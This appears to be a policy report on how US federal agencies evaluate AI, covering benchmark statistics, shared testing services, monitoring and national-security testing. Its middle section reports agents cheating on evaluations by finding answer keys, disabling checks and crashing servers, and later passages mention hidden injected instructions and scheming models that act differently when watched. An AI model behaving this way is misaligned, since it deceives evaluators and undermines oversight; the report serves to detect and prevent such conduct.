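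A second objection came from 18 civil rights and civil society groups in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance had tried out the draft on language models that recommend houses to buyers, checking whether the models steered people by race. It found that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, in choosing what to measure. An evaluator could follow every later practice and never look for discrimination. The groups want NIST to recommend tests of disparate treatment, where a model gives different outputs for identical requests from people of different protected groups, and disparate impact, where the outcomes for one group are worse.

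This objection matters particularly for federal agencies, because the Action Plan asked for guidelines to help them evaluate compliance with existing law. An automated benchmark can check part of this compliance cheaply. VA could ask each question twice, changing only the veteran's name, and compare the answers. Disparate impact is harder to test, since VA would need to know what happened to people after they used the chatbot.

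When the Alliance's staff read the raw data, they found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The test also used a language model as judge, and according to the letter, the whole process breaks if the company behind that model withdraws it. The groups ask for human review, monitoring after deployment, and advice on what to do when an evaluation reveals harm. NIST could easily cover human review and responses to harm in the document, but monitoring probably needs separate guidance. The groups also want some assessments to be mandatory, but NIST's guidelines are voluntary.

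The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to consider readers without technical training, because insurers and certifying bodies increasingly rely on evaluation results.

### These questions, or questions like these

Before VA reports how uncertain a score is, it has to decide what the score measures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) explains why by distinguishing benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

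Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can both matter to VA. If its 100 questions ask for the current payment rate of each of the 100 benefits it pays, VA wants benchmark accuracy, because the list is complete. If it took the 100 questions from last month's phone calls, it wants generalized accuracy, because it cares about those questions only as a guide to next month's calls. Generalized accuracy is less certain, because the questions VA picked might happen to be easier than most.

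Keller and colleagues recommend a technique that other fields have used for a long time, the generalized linear mixed model. It treats each answer as a contest between the ability of the AI model and the difficulty of the question. In its simplest form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

Here *p* is the chance of a right answer. The left-hand side, the log-odds, can be any real number, while *p* is always between 0 and 1. A chatbot with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (difficulty 0), a 95% chance on an easier question (difficulty −1), and a 27% chance on a very hard one (difficulty 3).

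The software estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question that nearly every model fails is probably hard, and a model that fails questions most others get right is probably weak. The technique is called "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities, such as each model's ability, with random ones. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions, which lets the evaluator generalize to questions that aren't on the test. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), for example, uses a mixed model to compare versions of Google's Gemini, with difficulty varying across 428 questions and nine subtests.

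Keller and colleagues applied the technique to 22 leading language models on three popular benchmarks. One of these, GPQA-Diamond, consists of science questions. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, according to NIST's *New Report*. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. People and models may struggle with different things, or the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, VA shouldn't assume that the chatbot will be safe on questions its staff consider easy.

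The technique can also distinguish between the two chatbots in the Princeton researchers' argument. In one set of tasks, the models answered word problems about simple tables. In another, they judged whether an argument was logically valid. A group of the models averaged roughly 83% on both sets. On the table problems, a model tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong, and the questions differed more from one another. On the logic tasks, models were more likely to change their answers to the same question between attempts.

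Mixed models often give narrower margins of error than simpler methods, but they require more assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions. An agency without a statistician can still use the ordinary average and the textbook margin of error, which NIST considers valid for generalized accuracy, though less precise.

However, no statistical method can correct for badly chosen questions. Generalized accuracy on the statutes exam applies only to questions like those in statutes exams.

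### How much a five-point lead is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice between the two kinds of accuracy matters. VA asks a chatbot 100 questions, five times each, and scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The mean score is 0.80.

Scores vary for two reasons. The chatbot sometimes answers the same question differently, which gives a within-question variance of 0.06. Some questions are harder than others, which gives a between-question variance of 0.10. (The two add up to 0.16, as they must for right-or-wrong answers with a mean of 0.80, because 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16.)

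The standard error is roughly how far a score typically lands from the true value through luck alone. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed and only the chatbot's inconsistency matters. VA has 500 answers over which to average it out:

√(0.06 / 500) = 0.011, or 1.1 points

For generalized accuracy, VA must add the luck of the draw in choosing 100 questions:

√(0.10 / 100 + 0.06 / 500) = 0.033, or 3.3 points

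A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate. VA can therefore say that the chatbot's accuracy is between 78% and 82% on these questions, but it has to give the wider range of 73% to 87% for questions like these.

Repeating the same questions more often barely narrows the wider range. With 50 runs of each question instead of five, the standard error for generalized accuracy falls from 3.3 points to 3.2. Using more questions would help much more. Asking 500 different questions once each would give VA as many answers as the original test and cut the standard error to 1.8 points. But with only one answer to each question, VA couldn't tell a chatbot that answers inconsistently from one that always gets the same questions wrong. Asking 250 questions twice each is a reasonable compromise, with a standard error of 2.3 points.

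Now suppose a second chatbot scores 85%, and assume for simplicity that its variances are the same. The table shows how sure VA can be of the five-point lead.

| What VA wants to know | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot is better on these 100 questions | 1.5 points | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Which is better on such questions, if each answered a different 100 | 4.7 points | −4.3 to 14.3 |
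| The same, if both answered the same 100 and their results are moderately similar (correlation 0.5) | 3.5 points | −1.9 to 11.9 |
| The same, if their results are very similar (correlation 0.9) | 2.1 points | 0.9 to 9.1 |

The second chatbot is clearly better on these 100 questions. But if each chatbot answered a different set, its lead is weak evidence about next month's calls, because it may just have had easier questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and Keller and colleagues' data contain real cases of this.

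Giving both chatbots the same questions removes much of the problem, because a hard question lowers both scores and so has little effect on the difference between them. How much this helps depends on whether the same questions are hard for both chatbots, which the correlations in the table measure. VA can calculate the standard error of the difference without estimating the correlation. For each question, it can subtract the first chatbot's average from the second's, then divide the standard deviation of the 100 differences by ten, the square root of 100. With the figures in the table's last row, the standard error is 2.1 points.

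VA should therefore ask the vendor whether both models answered the same questions, how many there were, and how many times each model tried them. Even a lead that passes this check might not be worth paying for if it comes only from routine questions.

### When models cheat

The calculations above assume that a right answer means the model did what the tester wanted. This is not always true of agents, which can run code and sometimes search the internet, and so can get a good score without doing the task.

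*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes how CAISI searched the records of its own past tests for cheating, which the paper defines as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers set it up. It divides the cases into two types. In "solution contamination", the model finds information that gives away the answer. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automated scorer without solving the problem. VA's chatbot could do either. It might find VA's answer key on a public web page, or, if the scoring software rewards answers that cite a rule, it might cite one every time, whether or not it is relevant.

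CAISI found both types in tests of coding and cybersecurity. Some models looked up published solutions or later versions of the code they had to repair. Others switched off the checks that would have exposed a faulty repair. In one cybersecurity test, models were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw but crashed the target server instead.

Most of these kinds of cheating were rare. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, at least 0.3% of the records contained a success due to cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs, the figures for the two kinds of cheating were at least 0.1% and 0.2% of records. But on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the test with the crashed servers, the share was at least 4.8%. An error of that size could create or hide a five-point lead.

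Even a low average rate of cheating can distort a comparison if only a few models cheat, because the models that cheat less then look worse than they are. On Cybench, CAISI traced all the solutions that agents had looked up online to two of the models it tested. CAISI doesn't ask whether a model knew it was breaking a rule. Its *Background* to the research explains that an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way.

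Other evaluators have reported larger effects. Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, the site that hosted many of the answers. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

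These results are compatible with CAISSI's low percentages, because an agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating but can often pass an ordinary one without it. CAISSI's figures are also minimums, since they include only successful cheating that its reviewers detected. The models in its study date from 2025 or earlier, so if more capable models do cheat more, evaluators should expect more cheating now.

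### Checking transcripts and scoring

CAISI's first recommendation is to read the transcripts. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that an average pass rate can hide important details. But each transcript may contain dozens of pages, so people cannot read thousands of them, and cheating is rare enough that spot checks will probably miss it.

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISSI uses language models to review transcripts for cheating. Each reviewer receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It reports any cheating it finds, explains its reasoning, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The tool combines the ratings of three reviewers. For its published figures, CAISSI counted cases with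 an average confidence of at least 5.

The reviewers make mistakes too. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged anything suspicious, then had people check the results and refine the instructions. Disagreements between reviewers were useful because they revealed unclear rules. Giving the reviewers the intended solution also helped a lot, since without it they mistook legitimate answers for cheating. CAISI has since contributed these lessons to a joint paper with UK AISI and others, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. An agency that adopts such a tool could test it by mixing in a few transcripts in which the model is known to have cheated.

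Evaluators can also make cheating harder. In CAISSI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the center says that it now runs coding tests entirely offline and, in cybersecurity tests, lets models install software packages and visit only approved websites. It also suggests that evaluators:

- stop agents from editing the files that determine their score;
- add checks that the agent doesn't know about;
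- delete anything in the test environment that reveals the solution;
- fix the bugs that make unintended solutions possible.

Test rules can be too restrictive. In one test, CAISI had told models not to look up any information about a software flaw beyond what they were given. Human security researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it, so the rule would have made a model that followed it look less capable than it is. CAISI's new instructions tell models that they may use the source code but may not look up published attacks, and that crashing the server will count as a failure. Evaluators have to enforce such rules in the scoring, because otherwise a model can gain by ignoring them.

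Clear rules also make results easier to compare. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not make clear which setup to use, and CAISI learned of the difference by reading transcripts that the others had posted. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret can publish transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and hold back the rest. VA could ask for such a sample in its contract, so that its staff can read what a model did to score 92%.

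## Shared testing services and monitoring after deployment

Repeating tests, reading transcripts and checking the scoring take skilled people, and many agencies have few of them. One capable team could do some of this work for every agency. If 25 agencies are considering the same model, it would be wasteful for each to discover separately that it obeys instructions hidden in documents.

That team could measure the model's general abilities, such as reading long documents, doing arithmetic or answering in Spanish. It could also check the security of the servers that run the model and keep a list of known weaknesses, such as wordings that get past its refusals. These results depend on the model and its hosting, so they should hold for any agency that uses the same version with the same settings.

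But VA has to study its own data, workflow and users. A central team can't tell whether VA's chatbot will misquote the burial allowance, because that depends on VA's rules and search tool. It also can't tell whether phone staff will notice a wrong draft at the end of a long shift, or whether a widow will understand the answer. Some questions need work from both the central team and VA. The central team can measure how often hidden instructions succeed, but the damage depends on which records VA lets the chatbot open.

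### USAi and the agreement between GSA and CAISSI

The main shared service is GSA's USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies. GSA launched it in August 2025, the month after the Action Plan called for a procurement toolbox. By June 2026, more than 25 agencies were using it and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). USAi was free at first, but by September 2026 GSA was charging a platform fee plus usage costs (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

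GSA runs three evaluations before it adds a model, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. One tests safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech, one tests how well it answers questions, and one is red-teaming. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that GSA wanted to test a model without a system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its answers), then with an ordinary one, and then with a "negative" one. Varying the prompt is sensible because a model that behaves well under GSA's instructions may behave badly under another agency's.

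Agencies can see GSA's results, compare models side by side and track their own use. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said in FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) that each agency gets its own copy of the platform and that GSA cannot see other agencies' usage data. This separation protects privacy, but if several agencies each see the same odd failure once, nobody may notice the pattern.

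On 18 March 2026, CAISI and GSA announced an agreement to improve this testing. CAISI will help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows. They also promised resources for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) mentions guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards, and GSA also mentions checklists. NIST presents the work as a way to carry out the Action Plan's recommendation on agencies' own evaluations.

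In early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI news included the agreement but no guidelines or checklists produced under it. The list is incomplete, and GSA may have shared drafts with agencies privately, so this doesn't prove that the work has stalled.

GSA has also been slow to report on USAi itself. An official promised a public report on the first six months, according to Nextgov's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). In September, GSA (2026) listed its study of USAi as complete, with "Results coming soon". When the CAISI agreement came out, FedScoop asked GSA what its evaluation practices were and whether it would publish its assessments, but got no answer (*GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*). Agencies on the platform can see more than the public can, but outside researchers have little information for checking whether GSA's tests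 are any good.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, NIST launched another shared service, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). A data provider gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Companies and researchers submit models. NIST runs them on the hidden data and publishes the scores with margins of error.

AITE began with three tasks, all of which involve images. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials in each:

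- Quantum dots are tiny structures that trap single electrons. The model looks at part of a measurement plot and estimates the probability that it shows one dot, two dots or none (641 trials).
- In the genetics task, the model looks at a picture of a small region of the genome and judges whether a set of variants in it is correct (10,000 trials).
- In the public safety task, the model looks at three video frames and decides whether they show an emergency or similar event (3,000 trials).

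At launch, NIST had results for a single "example model" from fall 2025. Its average error rate on the genetics task was 56%, according to NIST's *AITE Test Results*. This measure gives equal weight to wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a set of variants. If it is a plain average of the two error rates, as the name suggests, a coin flip would score 50%, so the model did worse than chance. A laboratory considering the model for this task could have ruled it out from these results without building its own test.

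VA could get the same kind of help if it provided a few thousand scanned claim forms and asked which models read them correctly. The results would show how the models compare on VA's own forms, but not how well the top-scoring model works with VA's instructions, search tool and staff. NIST cautions in its *FAQs* that people should not expect similar results on new data and tasks, and that its reports don't endorse any product.

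VA might also have to wait, because in the current phase NIST (2026) will accept a "very limited number" of new tests, chosen partly for how easy they are to add. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually.

Real claim forms are also sensitive. NIST says it will protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, the government's category for sensitive material that isn't classified. But its road map lists security strong enough for this kind of operational data as a feature of the finished platform, so VA should ask what protection exists now before it sends any veteran's file.

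In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for secure computation between organizations. They are researching ways to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Ideally, VA would keep its records, the company would keep its model, and both would learn the score. This is still research, so VA can't rely on it for a launch next month.

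### Monitoring a system in use

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) defines post-deployment monitoring as measuring an AI system, and the parts that interact with it directly, once it is in at least partial working use. The report draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers.

The definition is broad enough to include repeating an old test on a live system. But VA would learn different things from repeating its test and from studying real use. If it asks the chatbot the same 500 questions every month, a large fall in the score suggests that something in the system has changed. But if Congress creates a new benefit in May, the score could stay at 97% while the chatbot gets every question about that benefit wrong. VA would find this out by reading what veterans ask.

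Real use is harder to interpret, though, because nobody has graded the chatbot's answers. Complaints may also rise because the chatbot got worse or because more people with difficult cases started using it. VA could rerun the fixed test to help tell these two causes apart.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The VA examples in this table are invented.

| Category | What VA might check | A problem that Rao and colleagues report |
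|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether last week's answers were right | Testers often lack reliable correct answers to compare with |
| Operational | How often the search tool times out | Logs are scattered across different parts of the system |
| Human factors | Whether veterans understand the answers | Little is known about what users want or how the system changes their behavior |
| Security | Whether anyone is trying to extract other people's records | Some models may behave differently when they detect monitoring |
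| Compliance | Whether the chatbot opens only the records it is allowed to use | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether fewer eligible widows apply for benefits | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any single incident report |

Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. They are also hard to measure. An attendee warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so VA could easily conclude that most veterans dislike a chatbot that most find useful. Staff may also use AI on personal accounts, where the agency can't monitor it.

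Other problems affect every category. Attendees wanted trusted standards for monitoring and thresholds for when a change in performance should lead to a review. They were unsure how to respond to anomalies or who was responsible for fixing them. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and privacy commitments may prevent them from sharing their logs.

NIST AI 800-4 catalogs these problems but does not explain how to solve them. OMB requires agencies to monitor their high-impact AI, but officials who consult the document for instructions will mostly find that other people have the same questions.

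### One model, two agencies

One workshop attendee asked how to validate a model in one setting and then take it to another. Suppose VA uses a model from USAi to summarize veterans' letters for its staff and has been happy with it for six months. The Small Business Administration (SBA) now wants to use the same model to flag loan applications that may be fraudulent. (The case and its figures are invented.)

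SBA can reuse GSA's tests of the model and the security review of its servers if SBA runs the same version in the same place, but SBA's own official must sign the authorization to operate. SBA can also copy VA's testing software, statistical methods and contract terms.

VA's list of failures may be its most useful resource. For example, if a sentence hidden in a letter once made the model leave a debt out of its summary, a dishonest borrower could hide a sentence in a loan application saying that the invoices are genuine. SBA should test for this before launch.

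VA's successes are much less informative for SBA. VA may have seen no such attacks because hardly anyone gains by fooling a summarizer, whereas a fraudster could gain a great deal by fooling SBA. Good summaries are also poor evidence that a model can spot a forged invoice. And VA's staff can check a summary against the letter, but if SBA's investigators see only the flagged applications, they won't see the frauds the model missed.

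The legal duties may differ too. If SBA delays or refuses loans mainly because of the flags, the use is probably high-impact, and SBA needs its own testing and impact assessment. GSA's *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Whitman, 2025) makes a similar distinction, putting the agency's general chatbot in the lowest of three tiers and calling for more oversight of high-impact uses.

Even test results from another agency's fraud detector could mislead SBA. Suppose the detector catches 90% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones at both agencies, but fraud is ten times as common at the other agency. A larger share of the flagged applications would then be honest at SBA than at the other agency.

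| | Other agency | SBA |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent applications | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent applications flagged | 9,000 | 900 |
| Honest applications flagged | 4,500 | 4,950 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 15% |

The detector is equally accurate at both agencies, but at SBA more than five out of six applicants it flags are honest. An investigator who had heard good things about it from the other agency might trust it far too much.

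SBA could choose a stricter setting that wrongly flags only 1% of honest applications but catches only 80% of the fraud. The better choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If each missed fraud costs $50,000 and each wrongly flagged business loses $500 while it waits, the original setting costs about $7.5 million and the stricter one $10.5 million. If each missed fraud still costs $50,000 but each wrongly flagged business loses $5,000 instead, the original setting costs about $29.8 million and the stricter one $15 million. NIST's public safety test also combines misses and false alarms in a weighted score, but no single set of weights would suit every agency.

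SBA would find it hard to track how much fraud the detector misses. With the original setting, about 94,000 applications go unflagged, and 100 of them are fraudulent. If investigators checked 1,000 unflagged applications at random, they would expect to find about one fraud. If the detector became twice as likely to miss fraud, they would expect to find about two, and they couldn't tell whether the increase was due to chance. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that correct answers for live systems are often late, expensive or never available. SBA could add made-up fraudulent applications to the stream and count how many the detector catches, then later review the loans that defaulted.

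### The risk that a score becomes an approval

Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, argues for shared testing in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). Palmer says that agencies have tended to run separate pilots and solve the same problems repeatedly. With USAi, GSA handles the buying and testing so that agencies "can just rapidly turn the key and start using AI". This helps small agencies most, because an office with no statistician or security tester may otherwise do no serious testing, and even a fairly basic central test could be an improvement.

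The objection is that busy officials will treat GSA's score as permission to go ahead. GSA has been somewhat inconsistent about how much vetting is left to users. Shive said that users have an obligation to vet models and that the scores give them a baseline. According to FedScoop, Whitman has acknowledged that a shared service has "drawbacks" and said that USAi is meant for general uses. But the phrase "turn the key" suggests that little work remains. Whitman has also said that GSA approves "model families", and an official could easily take that approval to cover a newer model in the family that GSA hasn't tested, or a use that GSA didn't have in mind, such as fraud detection.

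GSA hasn't published its report on the USAi trial, so it's hard to know how often this happens. In the best-known dispute over a central finding, agencies instead went ahead despite a bad result. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that GSA had kept xAI's chatbot Grok off USAi largely because of safety concerns. An internal GSA report found that Grok's safety failures were not limited to edge cases. GSA still kept Grok on its purchasing schedule, the catalog from which agencies buy. In February 2026, the Pentagon agreed to allow Grok into classified systems, and Senator Warren's office (2026) criticized the department for reportedly ignoring the concerns of GSA and the NSA.

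The Pentagon may have had good reasons. Officials found Grok effective at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games, and weak safeguards may matter less in that setting than in a chatbot for the public. But the case suggests that agencies under pressure to adopt AI may ignore a central test result when it is inconvenient. They could just as easily rely on a favorable one to avoid doing their own testing.

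Shared testing also spreads mistakes. If GSA used a benchmark with errors in its answer key, more than 25 agencies could choose the wrong model at once. If the agencies ran their own tests, at least one of them might notice the errors.

Shared testing is still worth having because many agencies would otherwise test badly or not at all. GSA could reduce the risk by publishing, next to each score, the exact model version and settings it tested and what the tests didn't cover. The checklists that GSA and CAISI promised in March could require an agency to record its own results on local data before it moves a model from trial to everyday use.

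## How national-security evaluation differs from civilian evaluation

GSA had doubts about Grok but could not stop the Pentagon from allowing it into classified systems. Most of the AI rules that VA must follow don't apply to those systems, because OMB's rules don't cover national security systems. Different officials write the rules for these systems, much of the test evidence is secret, and people harmed by a mistake may never find out about it.

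### What makes a system a national security system

Congress defines "national security system" in section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code, and NIST reproduces the definition on its website. A system qualifies if its use involves intelligence activities, code-making or code-breaking for national security, command of military forces, or equipment that is part of a weapon, or is otherwise "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions". A system also qualifies if the government protects it at all times under its procedures for classified information.

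Congress excluded routine business systems, such as payroll and logistics, only from the "critical" category. An Army payroll system is normally an ordinary federal system, but a payroll system for undercover officers would still be a national security system if its records were classified.

Whether a system counts as a national security system doesn't depend on which agency owns it, and civilian agencies run some of them. On 12 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which deals with the cybersecurity of these systems, and addressed it to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs among others. A classified VA database of veterans who served on secret missions would be a national security system, but VA's benefits chatbot isn't. Agencies may disagree about which systems qualify, so Trump ordered a working group to sort out the civilian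 agencies' lists.

OMB's M-25-21 does not apply to AI in a national security system, so an agency using such AI doesn't have to follow the memo's seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. It may still choose to test the AI before launch, assess its impact and offer appeals. The Constitution and the privacy statutes still apply. NIST's cybersecurity standards also apply as a minimum, unless the Committee on National Security Systems decides otherwise. Those standards help keep intruders out of a system, but they don't help an agency check whether a model's answers are right.

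### Three questions that share a label

Officials use "national-security evaluation" for tests that answer quite different questions:

- What could the model help an attacker do?
- Can soldiers and intelligence analysts rely on it in their own work?
- Is a foreign model safe to adopt? Congress has already answered this in part for the Pentagon. It prohibited the department from using AI from DeepSeek and other covered companies, with waivers for purposes such as evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

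National-security testers can judge the same behavior differently, depending on whether they are assessing the risk of misuse or the model's usefulness for government work. Suppose an analyst gives a model a captured recipe for a nerve agent and asks which steps would fail. A refusal would please a tester who worries about terrorists, but the analyst would need a different tool. Similarly, a model that is very good at finding software flaws may alarm the people who assess misuse but be exactly what the NSA wants for its own work. An official who hears that a model "passed national-security testing" therefore needs to know what the testers were assessing.

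The White House probably had misuse and foreign models mainly in mind when it wrote the Action Plan, judging by where the plan mentions national-security evaluations. With NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, it turned to the government's own reliance on AI. The War Department had already announced agreements in May to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

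### How the tests compare

| | Civilian test of an agency's tool | Test of what a model lets others do | Test of whether defense and intelligence staff can rely on a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Fraudsters, ordinary hackers and careless users | A skilled attacker with time and money | A foreign government trying to fool, copy or disable the system |
| State of the model | The finished system, with its filters and instructions | The model at full strength, with safeguards on and off | The version on the classified network, often adapted for the mission |
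| Access | Often only queries and answers | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the contract provides |
| Secrecy | Rules and inventories are mostly public | Results are often confidential or classified | Methods and results may both be classified |
| Who decides | An agency official, under OMB's rules | Usually the developer, since testing is mostly voluntary | A commander or agency head |
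| Remedy for affected people | Human review and, when appropriate, an appeal if the use is high-impact | None directly | None in NSPM-11 |

National-security and civilian evaluators differ in their access to models. A presentation by NIST (2026) describes agreements that give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release. The developers also waive their terms of service so that testers can try to "jailbreak" the models, or get them to bypass their safeguards. A civilian agency that buys a chatbot would have to negotiate such permission itself.

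A good track record is also weaker evidence of reliability when a hostile government may attack the system. If VA's chatbot has run for a year without leaking a file, that is some evidence that it won't leak one next year. But an enemy who finds a way to blind a military system has a strong reason to save that method for a war, so the system could work well for years in peacetime and fail on the first day of fighting. Testers therefore have to look for such weaknesses themselves.

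Outsiders who read a draft evaluation method can find its mistakes, as the Princeton researchers and the National Fair Housing Alliance tried to do with NIST's benchmark guidance. NIST also took public comments on its draft TEVV-Athlon framework until 6 October 2026, as reported in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Secrecy prevents anyone without a clearance from reviewing a classified method this way, but it also makes a test question much less likely to end up in a model's training data.

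The lack of a remedy also leaves testers with less evidence of errors. Suppose an intelligence tool confuses a traveler with a smuggler who has the same name. Officers question her at every airport, but she doesn't learn why, so she can't point out the mistake. Civilian agencies learn about many of their errors from complaints, but intelligence agencies mostly don't, so their testers have to search for false matches that nobody has reported.

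### Four properties and how to test them

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Trump gives each property a one-sentence definition and no pass mark, so testers have to turn the definitions into tests. Imagine an assistant that translates intercepted messages and flags any that concern an arms shipment. (The figures for it are invented.)

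Reliability is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The office has to specify the conditions, such as typed messages in standard Arabic, and decide what counts as a failure. If it can tolerate one serious mistranslation in 1,000 messages, 100 messages without one is weak evidence, because a system with exactly that failure rate would achieve this about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the office needs about 3,000 messages in a row without a serious mistranslation, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

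The definition of reliability in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also includes "a given time interval", which Trump's definition leaves out. The test should probably include one anyway, because a system with a 1% chance of crashing in any hour has only a 79% chance of running for a whole day.

A robust system keeps performing well when circumstances change, even "outside intended operating conditions". To test the assistant for robustness, the office could give it the same messages as noisy phone transcripts, in slang, and in a regional dialect. Suppose it translates 95% of the typed messages correctly, 91% of the transcripts and 62% of the dialect. If the office requires 85%, the assistant fails on the dialect. This failure matters even if nobody plans to use the assistant for dialect, because plans change in a crisis. No office can test every circumstance, though. The Department of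 Defense (2025) acknowledges in a guidebook for its test teams that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

Steerability is harder to test. Trump defines it as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues its given objectives. A tester could tell the assistant to flag any message that might concern a shipment, then only messages that name both a date and a port. If the number of flags falls from 140 to 12 and the 12 are the right ones, the instruction worked. But this test only measures outputs, and the assistant might have picked the right 12 because they all came from one sender. The tester could check by swapping the senders' names, or by examining the model's inner workings if the vendor gives access to them.

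The definition also doesn't specify who should be able to steer the assistant. If a smuggler writes "ignore this message" and the assistant obeys, it counts as very steerable, even though the wrong person is steering it. The test should therefore include orders hidden in the messages and check that the assistant follows none of them.

Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and results, and can "take corrective action as needed". This depends on the staff as much as on the software, so the best test is a drill. A tester secretly makes the assistant drop every message that contains a certain place name, and times the staff's response. If the staff notice after 40 minutes and need two more to shut the assistant off, and it handles 30 messages a minute, they have 1,260 messages to check again. The office can then decide whether it could accept that much rechecking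 during an operation.

Trump also wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify a system that a mission depends on. Testers can cut the connection to the vendor and see whether the system keeps working. They can also compare a digital fingerprint of the installed model with that of the version they tested. A match shows that nobody has changed the model since, but it can't rule out a backdoor that was there from the start.

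Some researchers worry that ordinary monitoring might miss "scheming", in which a model pursues an aim of its own while appearing to cooperate. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, proposes a roadmap for stronger government testing of reliability and "governability". Testers generally look for scheming by giving a model a chance to break a rule when nobody seems to be watching, then comparing its behavior with how it acts when someone plainly is. A model that behaves well in both cases may be trustworthy, or it may have realized that both were tests. These evaluations are worth adding for systems that act on their own, but a clean result doesn't give agencies a good reason to monitor less.

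### Benchmarks built for a mission

A commander also needs to know how well a system performs on the mission, and public benchmarks rarely help with this. For example, a model that finds cars in street photographs may not find a tank under a camouflage net in an image taken from 10,000 feet.

Congress ordered some of the missing tests in December 2025, when it passed the annual defense law, the National Defense Authorization Act. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official chosen by the Director of National Intelligence, to set testing standards in proportion to risk. The standards must include benchmarks for common uses such as translation and object detection, and cover fairness and lawfulness as well as performance. The intelligence agencies must also apply their AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available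 models hosted in classified environments. A separate section requires each intelligence agency to track the safety, fairness and lawfulness of the AI it buys or builds, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

A mission-specific benchmark should include the same types of work as the mission, in the same proportions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an office uses a model to find military vehicles in aerial images and tests it on 300 images of each kind.

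| Images | Share of the office's work | Vehicles the model finds |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground in daylight | 10% | 95% |
| Open ground at dusk | 20% | 80% |
| Under camouflage nets | 70% | 40% |

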